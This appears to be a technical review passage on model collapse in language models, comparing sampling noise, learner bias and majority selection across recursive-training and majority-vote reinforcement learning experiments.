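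For smoothing networks, Gilestro therefore uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, Σ*p*ᵢ\* ln(*p*ᵢ\*/*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ\* is an item's true probability and *p*ᵢ is the model's. The divergence is zero for a perfect model and rises when real items get far too little probability. In the ten-item example it is 3.9. It would not suit an exact copier, because it becomes infinite once any real item has zero probability, so it would be the same whether a model had lost one rare item or a thousand.

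### A network that behaved like pure resampling

Benati and colleagues found no measurable learner bias when they trained a small feedforward network on data from a 30-state Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units each and was trained to predict the next state. They then retrained it in every generation on 100,000 samples of its own predictions until one state had disappeared. They repeated this process with 100 random seeds, for a total of 31,054 training runs.

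The first state disappeared after 310.5 generations on average. The distribution of these times closely matched the first-extinction formula, which assumes sampling noise alone and has no adjustable parameters. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions was 0.06. If the formula were exactly right, 99.4% of such experiments would show a gap at least that large. Runs with 20,000 and 50,000 samples per generation also matched the formula.

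With 100 runs, this test would reliably detect only gaps larger than about 0.14. But even a small constant bias has a large effect over 310 generations. In a simple list of 30 states as varied as those in the experiment, a state with a 0.1% share has a 52% chance of disappearing by generation 310 under noise alone. A conformity exponent of 1.001 would raise this to about 72%, and smoothing at a rate of one part in 10,000, spread evenly over the states, would lower it to about 16%. The network's bias was therefore probably very small.

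The difference between the two studies most likely comes from the learning task. The network used by Benati and colleagues had only 30 possible inputs. Each appeared over 3,000 times per generation on average, and even an input with a 0.1% share appeared about 100 times. The network also had more than 5,000 adjustable weights to represent 900 transition probabilities, so it could store frequencies almost as exactly as a table does. A network that generates images of digits cannot store a frequency for every possible image, so it has to generalise from its training images, which can introduce bias.

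The choice of measure may also contribute. The time of the first extinction depends mainly on the rarest states, so a bias that moved probability among the common states would have little effect on it.

Benati and colleagues conclude that noise determined the first extinction in their setting regardless of architecture. However, they tested only one architecture, and they call for tests on others, including large language models. A language model's training data contains some contexts millions of times and many others only once, so the model might behave like the small network in common contexts and show much more bias in rare ones.

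### Bias from the fitting method

The statistical method for fitting a model can also introduce bias. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Mayer, Luzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* that when these estimates are biased, the fitted distribution concentrates further on events that were already common, at the expense of minority classes. The problem can be severe when a model has many parameters relative to its data, as most modern networks do.

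As part of their remedy, Mayer and colleagues estimate the bias without knowing the true distribution, by comparing the parameters fitted to real data with those refitted to the model's own synthetic output. For a bell curve with 100 samples, for example, the refitted variance would be 1% lower on average. Training then penalises any such difference. Retraining a large model at every step would be impractical, so they use a hypernetwork, a network that takes in a dataset and outputs the weights of another network.

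They report that removing the bias slows collapse. Removing it cannot stop collapse caused by noise, which occurs even with unbiased estimates. Maximum likelihood gives unbiased estimates of simple frequencies, so it does not always favour common events, and Gilestro's sequence networks erred in the opposite direction.

### What chains of learners converge on

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) showed that a chain of Bayesian learners converges on their prior. It modelled a series of people who each learn a language from the person before. Each learner starts with a prior probability for every possible language, hears some utterances, and updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. The learner then adopts a language and produces utterances for the next person.

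The result holds if learners choose a language at random according to their updated probabilities. The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose that learners in some generation speak each language *h* with its prior probability P(*h*). The utterances *d* that they produce then have the probability P(*d*) = Σ P(*d*|*h*)P(*h*), summed over all languages.
2. The next learner adopts language *h* with probability Σ P(*h*|*d*)P(*d*), summed over all possible utterances. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(*d*|*h*)P(*h*). The values of P(*d*|*h*) add up to 1, which leaves P(*h*).

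Once the chain reaches the prior, it therefore stays there. It converges to the prior from any starting point, provided that every language can eventually be replaced by every other. The amount of data affects the speed of convergence but not the end point.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree on the right response to half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and the previous speaker's response, which is wrong 5% of the time. If the prior gives the first language a probability of 60% and the chain starts with the second, the chance that a learner speaks the first language is 36% after one generation and 56% after three, and it approaches 60%.

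If learners instead always adopt the most probable language, all of them choose the first one when an object does not distinguish the languages, compared with 60% before. In the long run, 95% of learners speak the first language, and the figure would be the same if its prior were only 51%. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) therefore argue in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong linguistic universals.

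However, such learners do not always exaggerate the prior. If the two languages agreed on only a tenth of objects and the prior gave the first a 90% probability, 76% of learners would speak it in the long run. The amount and quality of the data matter for these learners, which fits the earlier simulations reviewed in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*.

Neither kind of learner is conformist in the two-language example, and the starting language has no effect on the long-run outcome. *Structural Drift* describes similar chains, which it compares to the game of Telephone, but attributes the changes to finite-sample fluctuations. Its account is therefore closer to neutral drift.

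### Ten generations of two language models

Guo and colleagues applied the iterated-learning account to LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, starting with 50,000 passages of human text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations, on which they trained a fresh copy of the original model. The original model served as the prior. The distributions of the original model and the human text are unknown, but in one version of the experiment the researchers started with passages from an artificial grammar they had designed, so the distribution of the starting text was known.

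LLaMA-2 had lost much of the tail by the tenth generation, when its vocabulary had halved from 28,412 words to 14,209. Of the 50 grammatical constructions that Guo and colleagues also tracked, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity and the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "it was the oboe that she played" declined early, while simple subject-verb-object sentences persisted.

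Sampling noise can explain the loss of words that occur only a few times, but probably not the loss of constructions. Fifty thousand passages contain roughly half a million sentences, so a construction that appears in one sentence in 10,000 has about 50 copies. The probability that sampling noise alone would eliminate it within ten generations is below 0.1%.

Guo and colleagues also tried 5,000 passages per generation, a tenth of the larger sample. Noise alone would then cause losses about ten times sooner. They estimate that the chain would settle by generation 15, compared with 25 to 30 for the larger sample. This is only about twice as fast, which suggests that most of the change was directed. The estimate is rough because the main runs lasted only ten generations.

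Compositionality, or how systematically a sentence's form follows its meaning, rose and then fell in both models. In Mistral it went from 0.41 to 0.48 and then to 0.34, much as in LLaMA-2. Guo and colleagues attribute this to repeated learning, which they say first makes language more regular and then, when there is no need to communicate, makes it degenerate.

Compositionality might have risen at first only because the models were removing irregularities from human text. The artificial grammar controlled for this because its passages were regular from the start. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support for the theory. It then fell to 0.33.

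When Guo and colleagues kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored best on question answering, consistency and summarisation, compositionality ended at 0.48 and the vocabulary shrank by only a fifth. With a scoring model from a different family, compositionality ended at 0.47. When they kept a random 70%, it ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from no filtering. Selection by an outside standard can therefore protect part of the tail, at least for ten generations.

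The low temperature in the main runs added some majority selection. The next table compares three temperatures for LLaMA-2 without filtering.

| Measure | Human text at start | Generation 10, *T* = 1.0 | Generation 10, *T* = 0.8 | Generation 10, *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of English verb forms | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Word-frequency exponent | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

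At a temperature of 1.0, verb regularity still rose by 0.19, about three quarters of its rise at 0.8. Compositionality fell by 0.04, less than half its fall at 0.8. The cut-off for unlikely words was probably still in place at 1.0, so these changes cannot be attributed to learner bias alone.

The word-frequency exponent does not fit a simple conformist pattern. It measures how steeply frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. Raising every word's frequency to the power θ would multiply this exponent by θ, so conformist copying of single words would increase it. Instead it fell, and it fell most at the lowest temperature. Temperature acts on words in context, so overall word frequencies need not follow the single-word rule. A lower exponent means that the surviving words became more equally common, although Guo and colleagues interpret the fall as a narrowing of the distribution.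 The smaller vocabulary is better evidence of narrowing.

Guo and colleagues also found that loss was linear in the logarithm of frequency, much as in published data on human learners. This does not identify the mechanism either, because the conformist rule multiplies differences in log frequency by θ and so also predicts a linear relationship if one measures loss as the change in log frequency.

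The chains that started from human text and from the artificial grammar ended with similar compositionality scores (0.31 and 0.33). This is some evidence for a shared prior, since majority selection would tend to preserve differences between the starting texts. But very different texts can have the same score, so comparing particular words and constructions in the two chains would be a better test.

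### When a sharpening learner is conformist

A sharpening learner is conformist if it favours whichever outputs are common, even though nobody chose that preference. If it favours particular outputs that happen to be common, it has an ordinary learner bias.

A prior that favors neither variant can still make a learner conformist, meaning that the learner exaggerates the majority. Guo and colleagues compare their results with a prior from research on human learners, a beta distribution with both parameters at about 0.03. Someone with this prior expects people to use one of two variants nearly all the time, but has no expectation about which one. If such a learner hears variant A in two of ten utterances and adopts the most probable frequency for A, that frequency is (2 − 0.97)/(10 − 1.94), or 13%, compared with the 20% observed. If A had occurred eight times, it would be 87%, compared with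 80%.

If the learner instead drew a frequency at random from the updated beliefs, the average would be 20.2%, slightly closer to an even split than the data. The same prior can therefore lead to conformity or to slight smoothing, depending on how the learner chooses a frequency. Griffiths and Kalish note that standard neural network training can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis.

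More data weakens this kind of conformity. If the learner heard A 200 times in 1,000, the most probable frequency would be 19.9%. But a temperature below 1 favours the majority just as strongly in a large sample as in a small one. An experimenter who finds that a learner sharpens should therefore repeat the measurement with more data before assuming the effect is permanent.

Whether a change is conformist can also depend on whether one counts words or patterns. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, "wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation. In terms of words, this is the opposite of conformity, because a form that is almost absent from human text displaced a more common one. But the change looks conformist if one counts patterns, because the usual "-ed" ending spread to another verb and replaced a rarer way of forming the past tense.

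The distinction also affects what developers can do. If a learner's conformity exponent is 1.05, generating one-token answers at a temperature of 1.05 would cancel the sharpening. It would not cancel a fixed preference for particular answers, which would keep raising the probability of those answers however common or rare they were.

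## Experiments that change how language models generate their training text

Researchers can isolate majority selection in language models trained on ordinary text by keeping the learner the same and changing how it generates text. If lowering the temperature, excluding unlikely tokens or searching for probable text loses more rare outputs than plain sampling at temperature 1, majority selection causes the difference.

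### The OPT-125M experiment

In the best-known experiment on language models, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, which gave a synthetic dataset as large as the original. Each new model trained on the previous model's output and then continued the same human-written blocks. The chain ran for nine generations.

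The main measure was perplexity on real test articles. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. In five runs that kept no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. A second set of runs included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and perplexity rose only slightly. Those runs also made ten training passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.

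The models generated their text with a five-way beam search, which returns the same text every time for a given model and block. Sampling noise could therefore enter only through the limited set of blocks and the randomness of training, while beam search applied strong majority selection to every continuation. The paper's theory covers only sampling and fitting errors, so this much-cited experiment does not test it cleanly.

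Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected under majority selection. They also produced a longer tail of text that the first model would almost never have generated, and these errors look like learner bias. In the paper's example, a passage about church architecture had turned by the ninth generation into a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

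Many of the generated texts repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was the cause. When they added a penalty for repeated tokens, perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty does not test majority selection, because the search can still choose the most probable text among continuations that do not repeat.

### Earlier losses of diversity

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) reported such losses before *Nature* did. When models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, most measures of linguistic diversity fell, and the variety of sentence structures fell markedly.

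Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small GPT-style model from scratch in every generation, so no pretrained model could restore outputs lost in earlier generations. The original data were 10,000 different logic expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". When generations after the first trained only on synthetic data, the model produced fewer than ten different expressions by generation 21 and only one by generation 39.

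Sampling noise cannot explain this speed. A learner that copied its sample exactly would still have about 800 of the original expressions after 21 generations and more than 400 after 39. Exact copying would also have lost over a third of the expressions in the first generation, but the number of different expressions stayed stable for about ten. The network must have been generating new expressions until a stronger effect removed them. Briesch and colleagues generated expressions at a temperature of 0.8, which corresponds to a conformity exponent of 1.25 for each token, so majority selection is an obvious candidate for that effect.

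Varying the starting data gave some evidence about which outputs are lost. When every starting expression was True, about a fifth of the first model's output was False, but the False expressions then disappeared. When every starting expression was False, the same thing happened in reverse. The initial majority survived both times, so the learner did not simply prefer one truth value.

Five runs started from an even mixture of True and False. Within ten generations, one had moved quickly to True, one had moved quickly to False, one was moving slowly to True, and two were still about even. Sampling noise alone would typically move an even split by less than two percentage points in that time, so something amplified small differences. Either the low temperature or a sharpening learner could have done so, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them without a run at temperature 1.

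### Six ways to generate the same dataset

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, come closest to making that separation. They ran the loop with six rules for generating text on two models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). Each rule produced ten models, from generation 0, trained on human text, to generation 9.

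The experiment used WikiText-2, cut into chunks of 512 tokens. In every generation, the current model received the first 256 tokens of each human-written chunk and generated the other 256. A fresh copy of the pretrained model was then trained for one pass on these continuations. Every rule for generating text produced the same number of training texts.

The table shows the change from generation 0 to generation 9 on three measures. Perplexity is again measured on human test text, so it tests the model and not the rule that generated the text. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences in a text that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-word sequences. Human text scores 89. The paper's formula is inverted, but the scores follow this definition. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which compares the overall distribution of generated text with that of human text, and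 100 is a perfect match.

| Generation rule | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity | SmolLM2 similarity | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | GPT-2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 13.4 → 14.8 | 91 → 92 | 91 → 84 | 29.3 → 58.6 | 95 → 99.8 | 90 → 7 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83 → 24 | 91 → 22 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 88 → 25 | 94 → 23 |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 83 → 57 | 95 → 68 | 29.3 → 48.4 | 85 → 70 | 95 → 70 |
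| Top-p at 0.95 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87 → 47 | 94 → 67 | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92 → 87 | 91 → 57 |
| Beam search, five-way | 13.4 → 88.9 | 7 → 3 | 4 → 1 | 29.3 → 78.1 | 17 → 11 | 1 → 1 |
| Greedy decoding | 13.4 → 90.2 | 7 → 3 | 4 → 1 | 29.3 → 82.7 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Nine rounds of recursive training with unmodified sampling did little harm to SmolLM2. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 cut diversity from 83 to 24, and the two deterministic decoding rules raised perplexity the most. Perplexity grows exponentially with the average error per token, so its logarithm is a better basis for comparison. The logarithm rose by 0.10 under unmodified sampling and by 0.57 at a temperature of 0.9. If the effects are additive, majority selection caused about five sixths of the damage at 0.9.

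By contrast, GPT-2's output broadened rather than narrowed under unmodified sampling. Its diversity rose to 99.8, well above the human score, while its similarity to human text fell to 7. Its texts also had less and less in common with one another. This suggests a smoothing learner that gives some probability to tokens that do not fit, which then enter the next model's training text. Drayson and colleagues describe the result as incoherent text completely distinct from the human original.

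At a temperature of 0.9, however, GPT-2 became repetitive, as SmolLM2 did. Both changes could occur if GPT-2 acts like a learner with a conformity exponent of 0.95. Unmodified sampling would then flatten its distribution a little in every generation, but dividing the exponent by a temperature of 0.9 would raise it to 1.06 and sharpen the distribution. This would also help explain why GPT-2's perplexity rose least at 0.9, since the selection would offset part of the smoothing. Nobody has measured GPT-2's exponent in this loop, so the explanation is only a possibility.

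None of the three measures tracks specific rare words or facts. A model could lose half its rare vocabulary and still avoid repeating phrases, so SmolLM2's stable diversity under unmodified sampling does not prove that it kept its rare outputs. The set-up also limits the damage, because every generation starts from human prompts and a pretrained model that has never seen the synthetic text. Both models are small by current standards. Drayson and colleagues did not vary the sample size, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining loss came from sampling noise.

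Human text reduced the loss of diversity even at the lower temperature of 0.9. When about a third of each training set was human text and another third came from earlier generations, SmolLM2's diversity fell only from 83 to 71. Choosing training texts with a detector that estimated how likely each one was to be human-written raised the final diversity to 80.

### Low temperature when old data stay in the pool

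The mathematics of accumulation predicts that keeping old data limits noise but only slows selection. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases in a language model. The researchers trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, on novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope. They added each generation's output to the training data and measured the error on other books, with ten runs at each temperature.

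The error rose by 0.000096 per generation at temperature 1 and by 0.0087 at temperature 0.7, about 90 times as fast. If those rates held for 100 generations, perplexity would rise by 1% at temperature 1 and by a factor of about 2.4 at 0.7. The learner was the same and data accumulated in both cases, so nearly all of the damage at 0.7 came from the lower temperature. In an experiment on a ten-state Markov chain, run only at 0.7, the learned chain became steadily more deterministic over 5,000 generations of accumulation, which also agrees with the theory.

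Benati and colleagues propose to counter this with an extra training step in which the model learns from its own samples drawn at a temperature above 1. The step held the LSTM's error steady but only slowed the damage in GPT-2. After 15 generations at a temperature of 0.8, GPT-2's perplexity was about 980 with the extra step and about 1,960 without it. The experiments did not include a GPT-2 chain at temperature 1 for comparison.

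### Truncation, repeated fitting and the number of answers

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separated the effects of a generation rule from those of a training choice. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers and then answered the questions again, for five rounds. In the standard version, it generated answers at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.95 and trained on each answer twice.

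They first show why a model that trains on exact samples of its own output has no systematic tendency to sharpen. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes an observed answer *y* more probable, which is the gradient of log *p*(*y*). The average over answers drawn from the model is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, and the last holds because probabilities add up to 1. This result is the training version of the zero expected change in neutral drift, and it applies only to the first small update from a fixed model.

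The model still sharpened in the standard loop, where the entropy of its answers, a measure of its uncertainty about each token, fell by 60% over four rounds. Top-p truncation contributed because it removes all choice whenever one token has a probability of at least 0.95. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so truncation left less choice as the model sharpened. Training on each answer twice contributed more. With one pass over the answers and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, although this was a single run.

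In another comparison, Sumit and colleagues varied both truncation and the number of answers per question. The table gives the share of entropy the model kept in each round, with two passes over the answers.

| Answers per question | Top-p at 0.95 | No truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 85.6% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 91.9% |

Truncation removed about 7% of the entropy per round whether the model gave one answer or four to each question, as expected from a selection effect. Giving four answers instead of one reduced the rest of the loss. However, three of the four figures come from single runs, and the experiment varied the number of answers per question, not the number of questions.

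The loss of rare outputs from repeated fitting need not be conformist, meaning that it need not favour common answers beyond their existing share. With one answer per question, the model is trained on a single sample for each context and moves towards that answer. Common answers are drawn more often, but only in proportion to their share, so no answer need gain on average even though entropy falls. A test for conformity would check whether the answers that were most common at the start became more common on average.

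Selecting training data by the model's own confidence is a clearer case of majority selection. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers that the model was more confident in, it retained 83.0% of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1% when they kept a random half. The 83.0% figure comes from a single run.

No published experiment appears to vary sample size and temperature together. Guo and colleagues varied each separately in the experiments described earlier. Varying both together would show directly whether a larger sample does much less to preserve rare items at a low temperature than at temperature 1.

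### Random draws that repeat

All the formulas for sampling noise assume that each text comes from fresh random draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that a common software setting can break this assumption. Their experiments used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary and compares it with that token's probability. A "seed" fixes the sequence of random numbers, so if a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every text receives the same random numbers at the same position.

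In one experiment, StableLM-2-1.6B was trained on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. When every text in every generation used the same random seed, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and one phrase appeared in nearly every text. When all texts within a generation used the same seed but the seed changed each generation, the proportion stayed above 0.95. It stayed above 0.99 when each text had its own seed, even if the same set of seeds was reused in every generation.

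The fast loss therefore requires random draws that are both shared and repeated. The first generation learns phrases that the draws happened to favour, and the same draws then favour those phrases again, so the sampling noise acts as a fixed preference. This preference is not conformist, because a phrase gains its initial advantage from the random numbers rather than from being common. A researcher who saw only the collapse could easily attribute it to majority selection by mistake.

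Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in the data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. They also ran eight models with a separate seed for each text. Five changed slowly. The other three became incoherent, though their phrases remained diverse, much as GPT-2 did under unmodified sampling.

### When one supplier writes most of the text

The public web contains text from many models, and some companies supply far more of it than others. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026), eight models of one to three billion parameters wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and each then trained on the whole pool, starting from its original weights. The experiment ran for five generations, with Phi-2 supplying 12.5%, 28%, 50% or 90% of the pool. Every text had its own seed.

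The experiment distinguishes a change in how fast a model's output shifts from a change in the direction of the shift. A second network turned each text into a point in a many-dimensional space, and the average point for a model's texts traced a path over the generations. A model in a concentrated pool has slowed down if its average point lies further back on the path it followed with equal shares, and has changed direction if the point lies to one side of that path.

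When Phi-2 supplied 90% of the pool, it mainly slowed the other models. After five generations the group was 2.7 generations behind in one run and 2.5 in the other, and this delay accounted for 72% and 64% of the measured change beyond ordinary variation between runs. When Phi-2 supplied 50%, the group was 0.75 and 1.3 generations behind, and delay and change of direction contributed about equally. No share of Phi-2 text brought the other models closer to Phi-2's writing than equal shares from all models did. When Qwen3-1.7B supplied half the pool, the group did not slow.

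This result counts against a simple version of the idea that majority selection pulls the group towards its largest supplier, but the design makes such a pull hard to produce. The training is light, and each model returns to its original weights every generation, so Phi-2's influence cannot build up in the weights. Liu and Han suggest that a large supplier that changes slowly keeps filling the pool with text from an earlier stage. Human text slowed the group in a similar way. When it made up half the pool, the models moved 42% less than when Phi-2 alone supplied half.

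The generation settings determined whether common function words such as "the" and "of" became rarer or more frequent. With equal shares, their rate fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in five generations. The models first lost their most common words, not their rare ones, because the settings penalised any token that a text had already used, and function words are the tokens that texts repeat most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the rate started at 302 per thousand and rose in each of the next four generations, and the models began to repeat themselves. A top-p threshold of 0.95 remained in place, so majority selection may have contributed to that rise.

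### How the original human text affects the loss

The same loop can also give different results with different source material. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) divided posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia into 800 groups. They ran two chains of 20 generations on each group, with synthetic text making up an eighth or a quarter of the new data. They looked for properties of the human text that predicted how much the output would lose in quality and variety of meaning.

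Groups with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more. Vocabulary variety was the most consistent predictor, significant in 11 of 18 regressions. Higher-quality text tended to lose less, as did text with more varied meanings, though less consistently. Sampling noise could explain the vocabulary result, because a varied vocabulary spreads the same number of words over more rare items. Majority selection could explain it equally well, because it also removes rare items. Kovač and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 1.5, which makes rare tokens more likely, but also used a cut-off that removes the least likely ones, so it is unclear whether any selection in their chains worked for or against rare tokens.

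In models trained on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind rarely affected another. Of the 21 significant predictors, only 3 linked a property of one kind of text to an outcome in another. A large amount of Wikipedia text therefore does little to preserve a rare phrase on Reddit, as one would expect if each context has its own sample size.

In a smaller experiment, Kovač and colleagues came close to testing the effect of varying the starting shares. They mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators in five proportions and had another language model rate the political lean of the output. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixtures became more moderate. Moderately left-wing mixtures moved further left, and moderately right-wing mixtures ended up on the left.

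All these starting points moved towards the same region, slightly left of centre. Learner bias would produce this convergence, whereas majority selection between left and right would have pushed mostly right-wing mixtures further right. The main change in the output was that neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. If neutral tweets were already the largest group in every mixture, majority selection could also have produced that change.

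## Experiments that train models on their own majority answers

In the experiments above, majority selection came from the settings for generating text. In test-time reinforcement learning, it is the training rule. The model answers each question many times and is rewarded for the answer that came up most often. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for hard questions without an answer key. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the same questions that will later test it, though it never sees the correct answers.

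### One round of training

1. The model answers a question 64 times. Each response contains some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the majority-vote pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

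The updated model then answers the questions again, so all the training data comes from its own output. Zuo and colleagues repeated this cycle 80 times on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. To reduce computation, they used only 32 of the 64 responses in the last step.

That step subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction κ of the responses match the pseudo-label, each of them scores √((1 − κ)/κ) and each of the others scores −√(κ/(1 − κ)). With 60% agreement, the scores are 0.82 and −1.22. If all the responses agree, every score is zero and the model does not change.

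In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every response giving the winning answer by *e*^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the previous model. Each update raises the winning answer's log-odds against each rival by 1/β. At β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three updates.

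Training on majority answers has the same form as curation by human preference, except that the bonus goes to whichever answer is already most common. He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share, the model ends up giving only that answer. A real training step moves the model only part of the way towards the idealised result, so convergence takes longer in practice.

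### The gains, and when the majority has to be right

Zuo and colleagues used the method to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy fell slightly on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A single question contributes to these gains only if its most common answer is right. Zuo and colleagues saw much larger gains on easy problems than on hard ones. When they trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% at the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% at the hardest.

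On AIME 2024, however, accuracy tripled even though only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly earns no reward because it doesn't match the wrong pseudo-label. Most wrong answers fell into this category because they varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Counting these cases, 92% of the rewards were correct.

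That 92% can be misleading because, when the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every correct answer earns 0. If 16.6% of responses give the wrong majority answer, each of them scores 2.24 and each correct response scores −0.45. Training on that question therefore works against the correct answer, however many of the other rewards are right.

Transfer between questions explains the gains better than convergence on each question's first majority answer. On a set of problems from another American competition, single answers from the trained model were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority votes. Convergence alone could not have raised accuracy above that of those votes.

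He and colleagues tested transfer in an extreme case. They chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained a model with the majority answers as labels. The model settled on its wrong answers to those problems but improved on other benchmarks. In another experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time and rewarded confidence instead of agreement. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. Training mostly strengthened the model's existing preferences on the training problem, and the improvement appeared on other problems.

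Longer training on more problems can reverse the gains. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and found that majority rewards at first worked as well as rewards based on the true answers. Agreement then kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning only delayed the fall to around step 1,000. In 600-step runs, accuracy fell with 512 or more training problems but not with 32 or 128.

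He and colleagues call this fall in accuracy "model collapse", but a model can lose its rare outputs without becoming less accurate. In the stable run with 32 problems, agreement quickly approached 100%, so nearly all minority answers to those problems disappeared.

### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the pseudo-labels. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Finite-rollout variation occurs when the winner of a particular vote differs from the model's most probable answer. (A rollout is one sampled response.)

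Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability ρ. The developers take *m* samples, where *m* is odd to prevent ties. Let *B* be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the probability that the vote picks the less probable answer. The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

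If the model's most probable answer is right, *U* = *V*, and errors come only from unlucky votes. If it is wrong, *U* = 1 − *V*, and only an unlucky vote can produce the correct label. Wang and colleagues bound the chance of such a vote:

*V* ≤ exp(−2*m*|ρ − 1/2|²).

At ρ = 0.4, as in the earlier voting table, the correct answer's chance of winning falls from 40% with one sample to 32% with five and about 12% with 33, and it approaches zero as *m* grows. The bound is loose, allowing up to 52% at 33 samples, but it shows that the chance falls at least exponentially.

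More votes can therefore make the labels more accurate overall while removing correct answers from some questions. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for 70% of the questions and 0.4 for the rest. The share of wrong labels falls from 46% with one sample per question to 30% with unlimited samples. All the remaining errors are on the questions where ρ is 0.4, because the correct answer never wins the vote on those questions.

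The formula assumes two possible answers. When wrong answers are scattered among several alternatives, a correct answer that the model gives 40% of the time could easily be the most common, and voting over more samples would then make it more likely to win.

### Noise in the vote and noise in the training sample

Noise in the majority vote helps preserve minority answers because it lets them win sometimes. They can still be lost through noise in the training sample, since a small set of labels may contain none of them.

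Suppose a developer collects several pseudo-labels for one question, each from a separate vote, and trains the next model directly on them. The table illustrates both effects by giving the chance that the training set is missing an answer the original model gives 5% of the time, when that model gives only one other answer.

| Samples per vote | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
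| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 93% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the same total number of samples, many small votes preserve minority answers better than a few large ones. "Sample size" is therefore ambiguous in these experiments, because it can mean the number of labels or the number of votes per label, and increasing these has opposite effects on minority answers.

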